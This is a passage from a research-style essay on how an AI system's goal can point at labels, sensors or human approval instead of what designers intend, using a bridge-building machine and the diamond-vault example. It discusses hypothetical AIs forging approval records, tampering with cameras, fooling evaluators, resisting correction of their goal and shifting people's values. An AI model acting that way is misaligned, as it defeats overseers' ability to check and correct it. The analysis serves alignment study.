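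In 2016 Everitt and colleagues counted indifference to self-modification as a defect, because an indifferent agent might damage itself by accident. Everitt and Hutter later presented much the same indifference as a way to keep an agent open to correction. The contrast is a little surprising, but I don't think either paper is wrong.

Everitt and Hutter say the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. For a company that isn't sure it installed the right function, being able to change it seems worth the price of a tarpaulin.

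Goal preservation can also make an agent's shortcuts permanent. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a hedonist who only cares about the next three years. He takes out a loan that falls due just after that and plans to enjoy the money. But in two years' time the repayment will be within his horizon, and worrying about it will spoil his fun. So his best plan, judged by what he cares about now, includes making sure that his future self doesn't look beyond the original three years. Everitt and colleagues expect a similar problem with an agent that learns values by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in. If it foresees this, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Dewey's value learner avoids this particular problem because V stays the same while the evidence changes.

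Everitt and Hutter's results also require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other contractors could read the bridge machine's function, and would work only with machines that valued cooperation, the machine might benefit from changing its function to win their trust. For agents that plan for changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

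### Starting with the right function

Judging by the present function would also deal with the plank if the function already specified that a plank isn't a bridge, because the plank would then score 0 − 2 = −2. But the company hired a grader because the function didn't specify what counts as a bridge. An agent that judges everything by its present function is only as good as that function, and Everitt and colleagues concede that safety against self-modification doesn't help much if the original function is bad.

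A recent experiment shows how much this principle depends on the agent's starting point. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies it to agents that learn their estimates of reward and value from experience. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It uses its current estimates to score how both copies behave, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

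They tested this in four small gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a fault that an agent could exploit for extra reward. The ordinary learners exploited the faults. Agents with the check did about as well at the real task as agents that learned from the true reward. Training the copies for a while before comparing them was important, because a check after a single training step didn't reliably work. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its estimates had already shifted in favour of the exploit.

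The agent's success was only partly due to the check. When the researchers removed it and froze the reward model the agent had learned at the start, the agent still matched an agent with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check helped where that early model contained errors.

One of the gridworlds shows the same problem as the screen example. The agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The check prevented this exploit only when the researchers gave the agent a world model that tracked the tomatoes' real state.

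The agents also needed some early experience without exploits. In a box-moving gridworld, 300 training steps in a version without the fault were enough in every run, but with no such training the check made no difference. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the check would also fail if the agent had already learned to value the wrong thing. They mention a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting boosts instead of finishing the course. If the agent's reward model had learned to reward boosts, the check would allow the agent to collect more of them.

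## Learning the human record instead of the thing recorded

Since the bridge company can't write down the right function, it has to rely on the grader's verdicts. Suppose it collects 1,000 films of building projects, has the grader mark each one "bridge" or "not a bridge", and trains the machine to tell the two groups apart. The machine then scores its plans by whatever distinction it has learned. *Stable Pointers to Value II* uses much the same example to compare three ways of doing this.

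### Classifying pictures and classifying the world

In the simplest design, the machine learns a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs, here the camera's pictures, into groups. If no film showed a screen, a picture of a bridge on a screen will count as a bridge, and the screen plan will still score 9. The company can add films in which someone puts a television in front of the camera and mark them "not a bridge", which may lower the screen plan's score to −1. But the company would also have to film painted backdrops, scale models close to the lens, and tricks that nobody has thought of yet. Demski compares this to punishing a reinforcement learner for touching its reward circuits. In both cases, the rest of the machine may keep learning while the list of forbidden tricks stays the same.

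Like Hibbard's design, the second design scores the machine's model of the world instead of its pictures, but its classifier learns from the films which states of that model count as a bridge. If the classifier learns this correctly, the machine will reject even tricks that no film showed. The design also copes with changes in how the machine stores its beliefs, since the company can retrain the classifier on the original films after each change.

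However, a good model of the world includes the grader and the company's files as well as rivers and bridges. The classifier might therefore learn the label hypothesis, that a success is a situation someone recorded as a training example for this machine and marked "bridge". At a cost of 1, the machine could add a film of the empty river to the files and mark it "bridge". Under the label hypothesis, that plan scores 9, while building a bridge and having it filed scores 6. The machine's model can accurately represent both the empty river and the forged entry, and the plan still scores 9, because the classifier's output depends only on the entry.

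### Demski's argument

The argument that examples can't prevent this has three premises:

1. People label the examples from which the machine learns its goal.
2. The label hypothesis fits those labels at least as well as the intended concept does.
3. No negative example can refute the label hypothesis, because the company can't mark one example both "bridge" and "not a bridge".

If these are all true, the labels alone can't teach the machine that the company meant bridges.

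Automating the grader's job does not easily avoid the first premise. If a sensor checks whether a lorry can cross, the rival hypothesis becomes "whatever the sensor marked as a success".

The second premise holds only if the machine's model represents the labelling, a condition Demski doesn't state. A model that covered only rivers and steel could not express the label hypothesis. But a machine that deals with the company every day will probably need a model of the company. Once it has one, the two hypotheses fit equally well if the grader never makes a mistake, and the label hypothesis fits better otherwise.

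Suppose the grader gets 10 of the 1,000 films wrong. The label hypothesis still predicts every mark. The intended concept has to allow for a 1% error rate, and it then gives the actual pattern of marks a probability of

0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁸¹.

A common way to favour simple hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit it takes to write down. A learner that did this would prefer the intended concept only if it were at least 81 bits shorter than the label hypothesis. With ten times as many films and the same error rate, it would have to be about 808 bits shorter, so collecting more data makes the problem worse. The required difference could be smaller for a learner that understood why the grader makes mistakes.

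As for the third premise, negative examples can refute many hypotheses that resemble the label hypothesis. The company could rule out "whatever anyone calls a bridge" by filming a stranger calling a plank a bridge and marking the film "not a bridge". If an engineer overrules the grader and corrects the file, that rules out "whatever the grader thought on the day". But no film can rule out "whatever this file marks as a bridge", because that hypothesis matches the final mark on every film. A reader of Demski's post asked whether this was just overfitting, as when a machine that learned the piano in a green room concludes that the room has to be green. The designers could correct that mistake by moving the piano to another room, but they can't separate the films from their labels in the same way, because every film used for training needs a label.

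### Simplicity and prior knowledge

With perfect labels, the two hypotheses fit equally well, and a preference for simplicity could decide between them. Demski calls hypotheses like the label hypothesis "simple-but-wrong", though it isn't obviously simpler than the intended concept. It may only have to point to one field in one file, whereas "bridge" covers footbridges, pontoons and viaducts. But a machine that predicts the world well probably already has some concept of a bridge, and then the classifier only has to point to that. Examples that rule out looser versions of the label hypothesis also help a little, because the remaining versions take longer to specify.

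Designers could instead give the machine prior knowledge about what labels are for. A child who hears "dog" while looking at a dog doesn't conclude that dogs are things her mother has called dogs. But this knowledge is hard to state in terms a program can use. An informal forum post, *Half-baked idea*, suggests that people mostly care about things they can easily interact with, such as chairs, and that this could steer a machine away from pixels and single molecules. A commenter objected that atoms or cells might also fit whatever properties the designers wrote down. The suggestion seems even weaker against the label hypothesis, because people interact with files all day.

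Another reader thought the second design might still be close to right, if we better understood how concepts refer to things. Demski also felt that people should be able to explain the mistake to the machine, but he suspected the fix would require changing how they give it feedback.

### Asking about worlds without graders

His third design does change the feedback. People judge the machine's hypotheses as well as its examples, for instance by classifying invented cases. The company might describe a sound bridge in a world where nobody grades bridges or keeps files, and ask its staff whether it counts as a success. The staff would say yes, but a classifier that checks for a mark in a file would reject the bridge because the invented world has no files.

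This works only if the classifier has to judge each invented world by what is in it. The staff's answers are also labels, stored in a file in the real world. If the classifier can read that file, it can still learn the category "cases, real or invented, that the company's staff approved". Demski doesn't claim to know exactly how the design should work.

The staff also have to understand the cases. If the machine represents the river as billions of numbers with no obvious connection to beams and banks, someone has to turn an invented state of that model into a description that a person can judge. Demski calls this problem a Pandora's box. If the machine writes the description, the staff need a reason to believe it.

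### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study that problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and moving parts, too complicated for a person to operate. A predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera.

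The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not forecast what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

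Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast video alone.

| Case | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
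|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could detect | No | "No" | "Yes, it's there" |

As with the bridge films, the rival hypotheses agree wherever people can supply correct labels, and any human mistake in the labels favours the simulator. The two wrong hypotheses differ slightly, though. The simulator reports what a person *would* believe, so a planner that relied on it would have a reason to fool people. The label hypothesis rewards changing the record even if the change fools no one.

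Better labels help up to a point. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws, and a person secretly exploits flaw 9 and then labels the video. An observer who checked only flaws 12, 17 and 90 would miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right but would still miss an attack that depends on physics nobody understands.

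Christiano and colleagues examine the simplicity reply in more detail by considering a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. If the simulator takes a million lines of code and the dictionary takes ten thousand, a penalty on length will select the translator.

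Their counterexample is a predictor with a much larger model. The simulator's length depends on the human model, so it doesn't grow. The dictionary may have to become much longer, for example if the predictor represents the room as physical fields and the reporter has to translate from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and eventually to people and diamonds. Once the dictionary reaches ten million lines, the same penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, and that a finite physical world limits the dictionary's length to some extent. They still reject the penalty because they want a method that works in the worst case, though someone who only wanted a method that would probably work could reasonably keep it.

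### Research in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Since then, there has been more progress on understanding the difficulty than on solving the problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. They prove that, under training by feedback, every sufficiently capable system will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict. They also prove that training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

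The second result assumes that the training procedure does not favour any system over another that does equally well in training. Such systems can pursue different goals, and their behaviour in training gives no basis for choosing between them. The theorem does not give the probability that the wrong one will emerge, nor does it rule out methods that inspect a system's internals or favour some kinds of system over others. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the machine divide the world into the same variables, so the real problem may be harder than theirs.

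One alternative is to train without human labels, which would remove the first premise. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a language model generate its own labels for a task, choosing a set that consistently fits a single concept, and then trains the model on them. A version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained this way scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

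But the labels may be consistent with one another because they track a concept other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels or only labels from easier tasks. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

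No method was reliable across the tests. Canavan and colleagues used fairly small, older models and left out methods that retrain the whole model, so newer systems might do better. More worryingly, they note that people would use these methods mainly where they can't check the answers, so a failure could go unnoticed.

Other researchers put the knowledge into a model themselves so that they can check whether a method finds it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that a model can still represent something internally in contexts where it was trained to output something else. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue was the most effective way to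 reveal the fact. Methods that read the model's internals also helped, but less. These results suggest that the knowledge is often present in the model, but they don't show how to recognise it when nobody knows the answer in advance.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the labels but varies their quality. During training, the model learns to respond to many levels of oversight, from weaker to stronger, and in use it is supposed to respond as it would to an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the method relies on the model extrapolating correctly from the levels it was trained on. Friedl and colleagues show that feedback can't guarantee this.

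*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, where the 2021 work began, recast the task as telling apart cases where the diamond stays in the vault and cases where it only appears to. The Center's current plan is more ambitious. In 2026 Christiano came back as executive director and described it in *Returning to ARC*. The Center wants to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, use the explanations to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then train against any bad behaviour they predict. A footnote adds that such explanations could let designers define a training target by what *causes* a regularity in the data. In the vault, that might distinguish a diamond that appears on camera because it is there from one that appears because of tampering.

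The plan assumes that every such behaviour has a good explanation and that finding the explanations will be practical. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but gives the second less than even odds. He estimates about a 10% chance that the Center will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people across the board and make its researchers' work obsolete.

### Preferences that behaviour can't reveal

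Armstrong and Mindermann's result about learning preferences looks similar to the label problem. According to Demski's *The Pointers Problem*, the result shows that too many utility functions fit what a person does, and that preferring simple ones doesn't help. The learner can even get the values exactly backwards.

Suppose the site manager orders a bridge whenever she can. She may like bridges and always pick the option with the highest utility U, or she may hate bridges, have utility −U, and always pick the option with the lowest utility. The two theories predict the same choices in every situation, and the second takes barely longer to write down. Some theorems in decision theory show how to recover a person's utility function from choices, but they usually require far more choices than anyone could observe. Savage's theorem, for example, requires preferences over every possible way of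 assigning outcomes to states of the world, including absurd ones.

Armstrong responds that learners need more input from people than behaviour alone. People often work out correctly what others want, so they must bring some prior knowledge to the task, which designers might be able to build into a machine. That could settle whether the manager likes bridges, but it wouldn't solve the label problem, because a machine could know exactly what she likes and still have a mark in a file as its goal.

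### Labels that mix means with ends

People's labels can also express their beliefs about how to get what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

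They show with a three-state example that a small confusion of this kind can be disastrous. In terms of bridges, suppose the machine waits 100 days on average for a site, spends one day putting up scaffolding for a reward of −1, and opens a bridge the next day for a reward of 100, then starts waiting again. This earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 a day. Now suppose the learned reward function gives each day of scaffolding 5 instead of −1, because scaffolding usually means that a bridge is coming. Building bridges now scores (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a day, but leaving the scaffolding up forever scores 5 a day. The machine therefore never opens the bridge, and the company loses 1 a day.

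Ordinary training methods can produce this mistake. People often teach a machine by choosing between short clips of behaviour, and the standard method assumes that they choose by the rewards within each clip. But a person may prefer a clip that ends with scaffolding because of what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single-step clips, then with unlimited data and suitable comparisons, the learned reward equals each state's long-run value plus a constant. The machine then treats every useful step as an end in itself. They prove theorems about severe harm only for the three-state example, but expect similar trouble wherever the best outcomes can't come often and a machine can linger at a step on the way to them.

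A machine that understood why the grader liked scaffolding could correct for that preference. The label hypothesis doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding the grader, and it fits just as well when every label exactly matches what the company means.

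## How a goal can refer to something outside the agent

The bridge company can label an item in the machine's memory "bridge", but the label doesn't make the item represent bridges. Something has to connect the item to actual bridges, and not to pictures of them or marks in a file. Whenever a bridge stood at the site during training, the camera showed it, the grader recognised it and a mark went into the file. The item became active along with all of these, so its causes don't determine which one it represents. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that causes alone cannot determine what a representation is about.

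Philosophers often discuss this with the example of a frog that snaps at a passing metal ball. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or its brain may have registered only a small dark moving thing, in which case it made no mistake. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) asks the same question about a machine that gets reward when its camera shows piles of paperclips. Its goal could be paperclips or images of paperclips. Petersen adds that a machine that behaves as if it wanted paperclips above all else is just as dangerous even if philosophers decide it has no real values. A theory of what the machine's symbols mean is therefore useful here only if it helps designers control what the machine does.

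### Treating what people say as evidence

Sixteen years before Demski compared the problem to quotation, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, drew much the same distinction. He described three ways in which an AI might think of its goal. For the bridge machine, they would be:

- to build whatever its memory holds under "bridge";
- to build something that fits its present description of a bridge;
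- to build what the company means by "bridge", which the present description only approximates.

A machine that aims at whatever its memory holds can change the entry to "plank". One that aims at its present description has no reason to make that change, but it does have a reason to stop an engineer from correcting the description. Yudkowsky favoured what he called external reference semantics, in which the machine treats the description as a hypothesis about something outside the machine, so a correction gives it information about its target.

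What programmers say then becomes fallible evidence. In Yudkowsky's worked example, an AI is 90% confident that a plan is good in the sense its programmers are trying to convey. It considers 100,000 possible worlds and what the programmers would say in each.

| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is good (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
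| Plan is bad (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Probability that it is good | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

Even silence counts slightly in the plan's favour, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad plan.

The same arithmetic shows why this AI would gain nothing by forging an approval. If it typed the approval itself, the approval would appear in all 100,000 worlds, good and bad alike, so it would give no evidence about whether the world was good, and the probability would stay at 90%. The scheme would exclude the label hypothesis by treating an approval only as evidence of something else.

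The AI also has a reason to seek correction. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being what the programmers meant. Suppose the company wants either a footbridge or a road bridge, and the machine has a 50% chance of choosing correctly if it guesses and a 90% chance if it asks. If the right bridge is worth 10 units of value and the wrong one nothing, asking adds 4 to the expected value, leaving building costs aside. The machine would therefore give up 1 unit of value to open the gate for an engineer who could tell it which bridge the company wants, whereas the machine that merely ignored future changes left the gate shut.

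Such a learner must model its programmers as people who know something about the target and whose knowledge shapes what they say. A young AI can believe this only because the programmers told it so. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity and considers it harmless as long as the programmers really are reliable, but it limits how far the AI can trust them. If the AI has an independent reason to doubt them, their assurances can't remove the doubt, because unreliable programmers would give the same assurances.

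Yudkowsky himself raised the most serious objection. A machine could attach adjustable numbers to its goals, and raise or lower them in response to the programmers' statements, without representing any outside target. The numbers wouldn't be probabilities, even if we called them that, and the machine would really be pursuing whatever events change them. Dewey's value learner faces the same difficulty, since someone has to specify what makes one utility function the right one. In the worked example, the possible worlds are already sorted into good and bad. If the machine sorted them by whether the file contains an approval, a world with a forged approval would count as good.

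Yudkowsky argues that a machine's behavior shows whether its concepts refer to the outside world. If a machine changed its concept of the sky from blue to green and expected the sky to turn green, its predictions would fail and it would learn from the error. However, a machine that widened its concept of a bridge to include planks would get no such correction, because the planks would still behave exactly as it predicted. Only its prediction of what the grader will say might fail, and if it corrected its concept only to fix that prediction, it would be learning about the grader.

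Hibbard complained in *SIAI critique* that Bayesian reasoning was not enough and that symbols must be grounded in sensory experience. He may well be right about intelligence in general, but grounding alone doesn't exclude the label hypothesis, because the machine's experience of bridges includes their labels.

### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky's later Arbital article, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, presents the problem as a chain of causes. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but they can only point to it through the second person's eyes, her judgement and the button. A convincing plastic strawberry would also get the button pressed, as would a small robot that ran over and pressed it.

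An accident, like the grader's mistakes, supports the wrong hypothesis. If the second person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf a strawberry, only "whatever gets the button pressed" explains the label. The AI can't settle the question by experiment either. If it presses the button to test whether that counts as success, the label will appear and support the wrong hypothesis.

Arbital considers several remedies. The AI could stick closely to the training cases, for example by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could also describe the rival interpretations to people in words and ask which one they meant before trying anything. Alternatively, designers could restrict the goal to one part of the machine's causal model. For the bridge machine, they would allow "bridge" to depend on the river and the steel but not on the grader or her files. This rules out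 the label hypothesis directly, but the learner then fits its labels less well.

But a capable learner can recover the lost accuracy in other ways. It might define a bridge by an intricate pattern of surface features that predicts when the grader will be fooled, without ever mentioning the grader. Arbital suggests that limiting the concept's complexity might prevent this, and treats the problem as difficult but not hopeless. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes a toy version as an open problem. The task is to exhibit an algorithm that could spoof its own senses, and to show that it still pursues the real cause of its sense data.

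### Values inside people's models of the world

Restricting the goal to the river and the steel assumes that the machine's model contains something that matches what people mean by them. In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this assumption is the deeper difficulty. His *The Pointers Problem*, to which Demski's post of the same name responded, claims that human values are a function of latent variables in people's models of the world. A latent variable is something a model infers without observing directly. For example, people who see a smile and infer happiness care about the happiness.

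Wentworth treats a person as an agent that picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

E[u(X) | a],

where X stands for the variables in the person's own model. Most of these are latent, and the person may never learn their values. Someone can care whether a friend who vanished ten years ago has had a happy life and never find out. They can even care about people they will never think of, because choosing between two actions only requires working out what differs between them.

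A helper that maximises the whole expression as it stands adopts the person's mistaken forecasts. If it substitutes its own, better model, X may not appear in that model, in which case u has no input. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and to define "correspond".

Having people judge the results may not teach an AI what they value. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person won't notice a genocide in a remote country unless the pictures include its graves, so the AI may learn that people want genocides hidden rather than prevented. Asking people to rank the AI's actions doesn't help much, because they can't foresee all the effects. They may even lack the concepts to understand some actions, as premodern people would have with genetic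 engineering.

How often human and machine concepts fail to match is partly an empirical question. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a systematic mismatch across many vision models. One model's internal map mixed animals, food and furniture together until the company realigned it. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim describes concepts that machines have and people lack. Her example is move 37 from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Players can explain the move at length in retrospect but can't generalise it.

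*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues more optimistically that trained networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. Wentworth likewise thinks that even an alien would recognise trees as a repeating pattern, since examining one tree tells you about others. These arguments suggest that a machine would represent bridges. But graders and files are also real things with predictable patterns, so the arguments give no reason to expect the machine's *goal* to refer to the bridge rather than to one of them.

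### Depression and ghosts

Demski's *The Pointers Problem* gives a case where the match fails. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI could model all those links in detail and have no variable for depression, the thing people want it to remove. Its knowledge should make it a better helper, but it could convince everyone that depression was cured, which would be a disaster, or fall back on the cruder human model and not use its more detailed knowledge.

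A made-up example in *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i* shows why a better model might leave the variable out. In it, "bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furry, and "rubes" are red, cube-shaped and smooth. Once you know every trait of a furry blue cube, no observation corresponds to the question of whether it is *really* a blegg, though the question may still feel open.

Wentworth proposes that the AI find the most faithful translation between the two models and then serve the translated values. Demski has two doubts about this. First, there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise the failure instead of acting on the least bad one. Second, and more fundamentally, it isn't obvious that the person being helped would ask for a translation. You might trust a brilliant psychiatrist to judge how depressed someone is better than you can, even if you can't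 translate her theory into your terms, as long as you have good reason to believe that her estimates track the truth.

Demski therefore proposes that AIs maximise values according to models that *people believe* track what they care about. The AI's estimate of depression has to correlate with depression, not merely with people's estimates of it, because the AI could achieve the latter by fooling them. This would also exclude the label hypothesis. If a machine estimated bridges by reading a file and could also write to that file, nobody who understood the machine would believe that it tracked bridges.

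Wentworth still expects a general way of finding correspondences to exist, as long as the method can report an error when a concept has no counterpart. He and Demski largely agree on that point. They differ over who decides what a good counterpart is. Demski's answer seems better in principle, because a translation that people would reject on reflection can hardly serve their values. But it's also more demanding, because people would have to form justified beliefs about a model they can't read, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

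Wentworth raises a harder case by asking what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The natural answer is nothing. Demski makes the example more troubling by imagining people who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by the wishes of ancestral ghosts. If they learned the truth, they might keep those values and drop the explanation, or keep only the pleasures they never explained by ghosts. They might also try to work out which values the belief had distorted. They wouldn't trust their own first reaction, so an AI that only predicted that reaction would not have learned what they value.

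Turner objected that most of a person's motives don't depend on their beliefs about ghosts. Someone who protects their family would go on doing so whatever they believed about ghosts. This seems right about most people and makes total collapse unlikely. The objection applies less to values that people hold mainly for a stated reason. Another reader pointed out that a person who lights incense "for the ghosts" may also be conforming to custom, or may just like incense, and an AI would have to decide which of these motives to preserve.

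A complete solution to the pointers problem would still leave the label problem. Even if the machine could correctly match people's concepts to variables in its world model, it would also need a goal that refers to the right variable.

### Meaning as what selection favoured

A third approach starts from the history of a symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories, also called teleosemantics, in which a symbol gets its meaning from the functions of the systems that make it or read it. A system's function is whatever selection favoured it for doing. The version associated with Ruth Millikan focuses on the system that uses the symbol. For example, a frog's tongue uses a signal from the frog's visual system. Snapping in response to that signal helped the frog's ancestors survive because there was usually food in front of them.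 So the signal means something like "food there", and a frog that swallows a metal ball has made a mistake.

The theory is attractive here mainly because it allows a symbol to be wrong. If a symbol meant whatever triggered it, it could never be wrong, and showing the camera a picture of a bridge on a screen would satisfy the goal of building a bridge as well as building one would.

Demski's *Teleosemantics!* (2023) adapts the theory to symbols of every kind, so that a symbol means what something has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city but not the reverse, even though each carries information about the other. The mapmaker changes only the map to make the two match. The theory also allows a representation to be wrong throughout, such as the detailed picture that a blindfolded person in Paris may have of their surroundings when they think they are in London.

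The grader likewise chooses her marks to fit the site. Her mark is about the bridge, so a forged mark is a false statement about a river with no bridge. A machine whose goal was "whatever these marks were meant to reflect" would have no reason to forge one. To pursue that goal, it would have to work out what the process behind its evidence was meant to reflect, even when that process went wrong, as when a bribed grader doesn't choose her marks to fit the site. Demski deals with lies by looking to the whole community of speakers, which works to keep its words accurate even when one speaker lies.

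But the machine's concept of a bridge arose differently from the grader's marks. Training shaped the concept, and may have selected for tracking either the world or the feedback. Which one it selected for seems to differ between parts of the machine.

One part of the agent predicts the camera's pictures, and training adjusts it to reduce a measure of error called the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this with natural selection and argues that the function of a network's settings is the role they play in reducing the loss. Its example is a language model that learns to represent the state of a game board because this helps it complete its task. Similarly, a part that predicts pictures of the river does better if it keeps track of what is standing there, at least when the pictures are good enough evidence.

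The part that judges success has a different task, because its loss falls when its output matches the mark in the file, even if the mark is wrong. A frog that kept snapping at metal balls would starve, but training doesn't penalize a machine for matching a false mark. So by the theory's own standard, the machine's concept of success seems to mean "marked as a bridge". This is probably the strongest objection to using teleosemantics against the label hypothesis.

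A defender could appeal to a wider process of selection. The company trains the machine because it wants bridges, and it will presumably scrap a machine whose bridges fall down. Demski similarly notes in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* that gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's settings) optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. He also allows one expression to have two meanings. If he says "wire" when he means a hose, the word still means wire. So the machine's concept could mean "bridge" by the company's purposes and "mark" by the training procedure's. But the company needs to know what the machine will do, and the wider meaning doesn't change the machine's behaviour, just as the frog that mistakes a metal ball for food still swallows it.

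*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) summarises Fodor's related complaint about the original theory as the charge that functions leave content indeterminate. Evolution favoured frogs that caught flies, but the flies were also food and small dark moving things. Petersen is inclined to agree that a simple frog's states may have no exact content. He thinks extra senses narrow the possibilities, since a frog that also checks for warmth and smell isn't just responding to dark spots. For the same reason, he suggests giving machines several different rewards. A paperclip machine could get reward for the feel of wire and the tinkle of falling clips as well as for pictures.

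For the bridge machine, this might mean adding a load sensor and a count of lorries to the camera. That would defeat a simple screen, but "all the instruments read well" would still fit the rewards as well as "there is a bridge". Petersen cites Fred Dretske, who thought learning was important here. If a creature has a fixed set of senses, one can always say that a signal means "this reading or that one", but not if the creature keeps learning new ways to detect the same thing. This helps somewhat against the "all the instruments read well" hypothesis, but less against the label hypothesis, because a machine can also keep finding new ways to get a mark into a file. Petersen admits that people often satisfy the drives evolution gave them without serving the end those drives were selected for.

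The theory also has trouble with things that have no history of selection. In a well-known thought experiment, chance assembles an exact copy of a person in a swamp. Selection never shaped this "Swampman", so the classical theory implies that his thoughts are about nothing. Demski considers dropping the historical requirement and asking only whether a thing is structured as if something had optimised it. Gas particles that happened to spell "1+1=2" would then mean something. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose view *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes, replies that Swampman's states gain content once he starts to learn from feedback. For a machine, that reply again raises the question of what its feedback rewards.

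*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different limitation. Teleosemantics explains what a representation means in a system that is already organised to use representations, but designers have to create that organisation. They can use the theory to conclude that a machine has gone wrong when it accepts a forged mark, but only if they have already given its concept the function of tracking bridges.

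Demski suggests giving the machine feedback on how it interprets feedback. People would tell it that "reward comes from doing the task" is a better way to think than "reward comes from whatever sets the number", even though the second usually predicts the reward slightly better. This would only work if the machine treated every signal as a stand-in for something else, including the signals about how to interpret signals. Demski notes that the idea resembles Yudkowsky's approach in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), but he doubts that text contains enough to make it work.

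## Changing the people whose values define the goal

Suppose the company solves the problems of reference. The machine's goal now refers to what the grader values rather than to her marks, and the machine can match her idea of a bridge to something in its own model. It gains nothing by forging an entry in the file or fooling her into thinking there is a bridge. But a version of the plank plan can still work. If the machine can get the grader to *want* a plank, perhaps by dwelling on how noisy lorries are, then a plank across the river really is what she values.

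This is Demski's hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, as *The Pointers Problem* puts it, the AI might wirehead itself, and in the hard problem it might wirehead us. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent serves whatever people value.
2. The agent is still uncertain what that is.
3. The agent's actions can affect what people value.
4. Some values are cheaper to satisfy than others.

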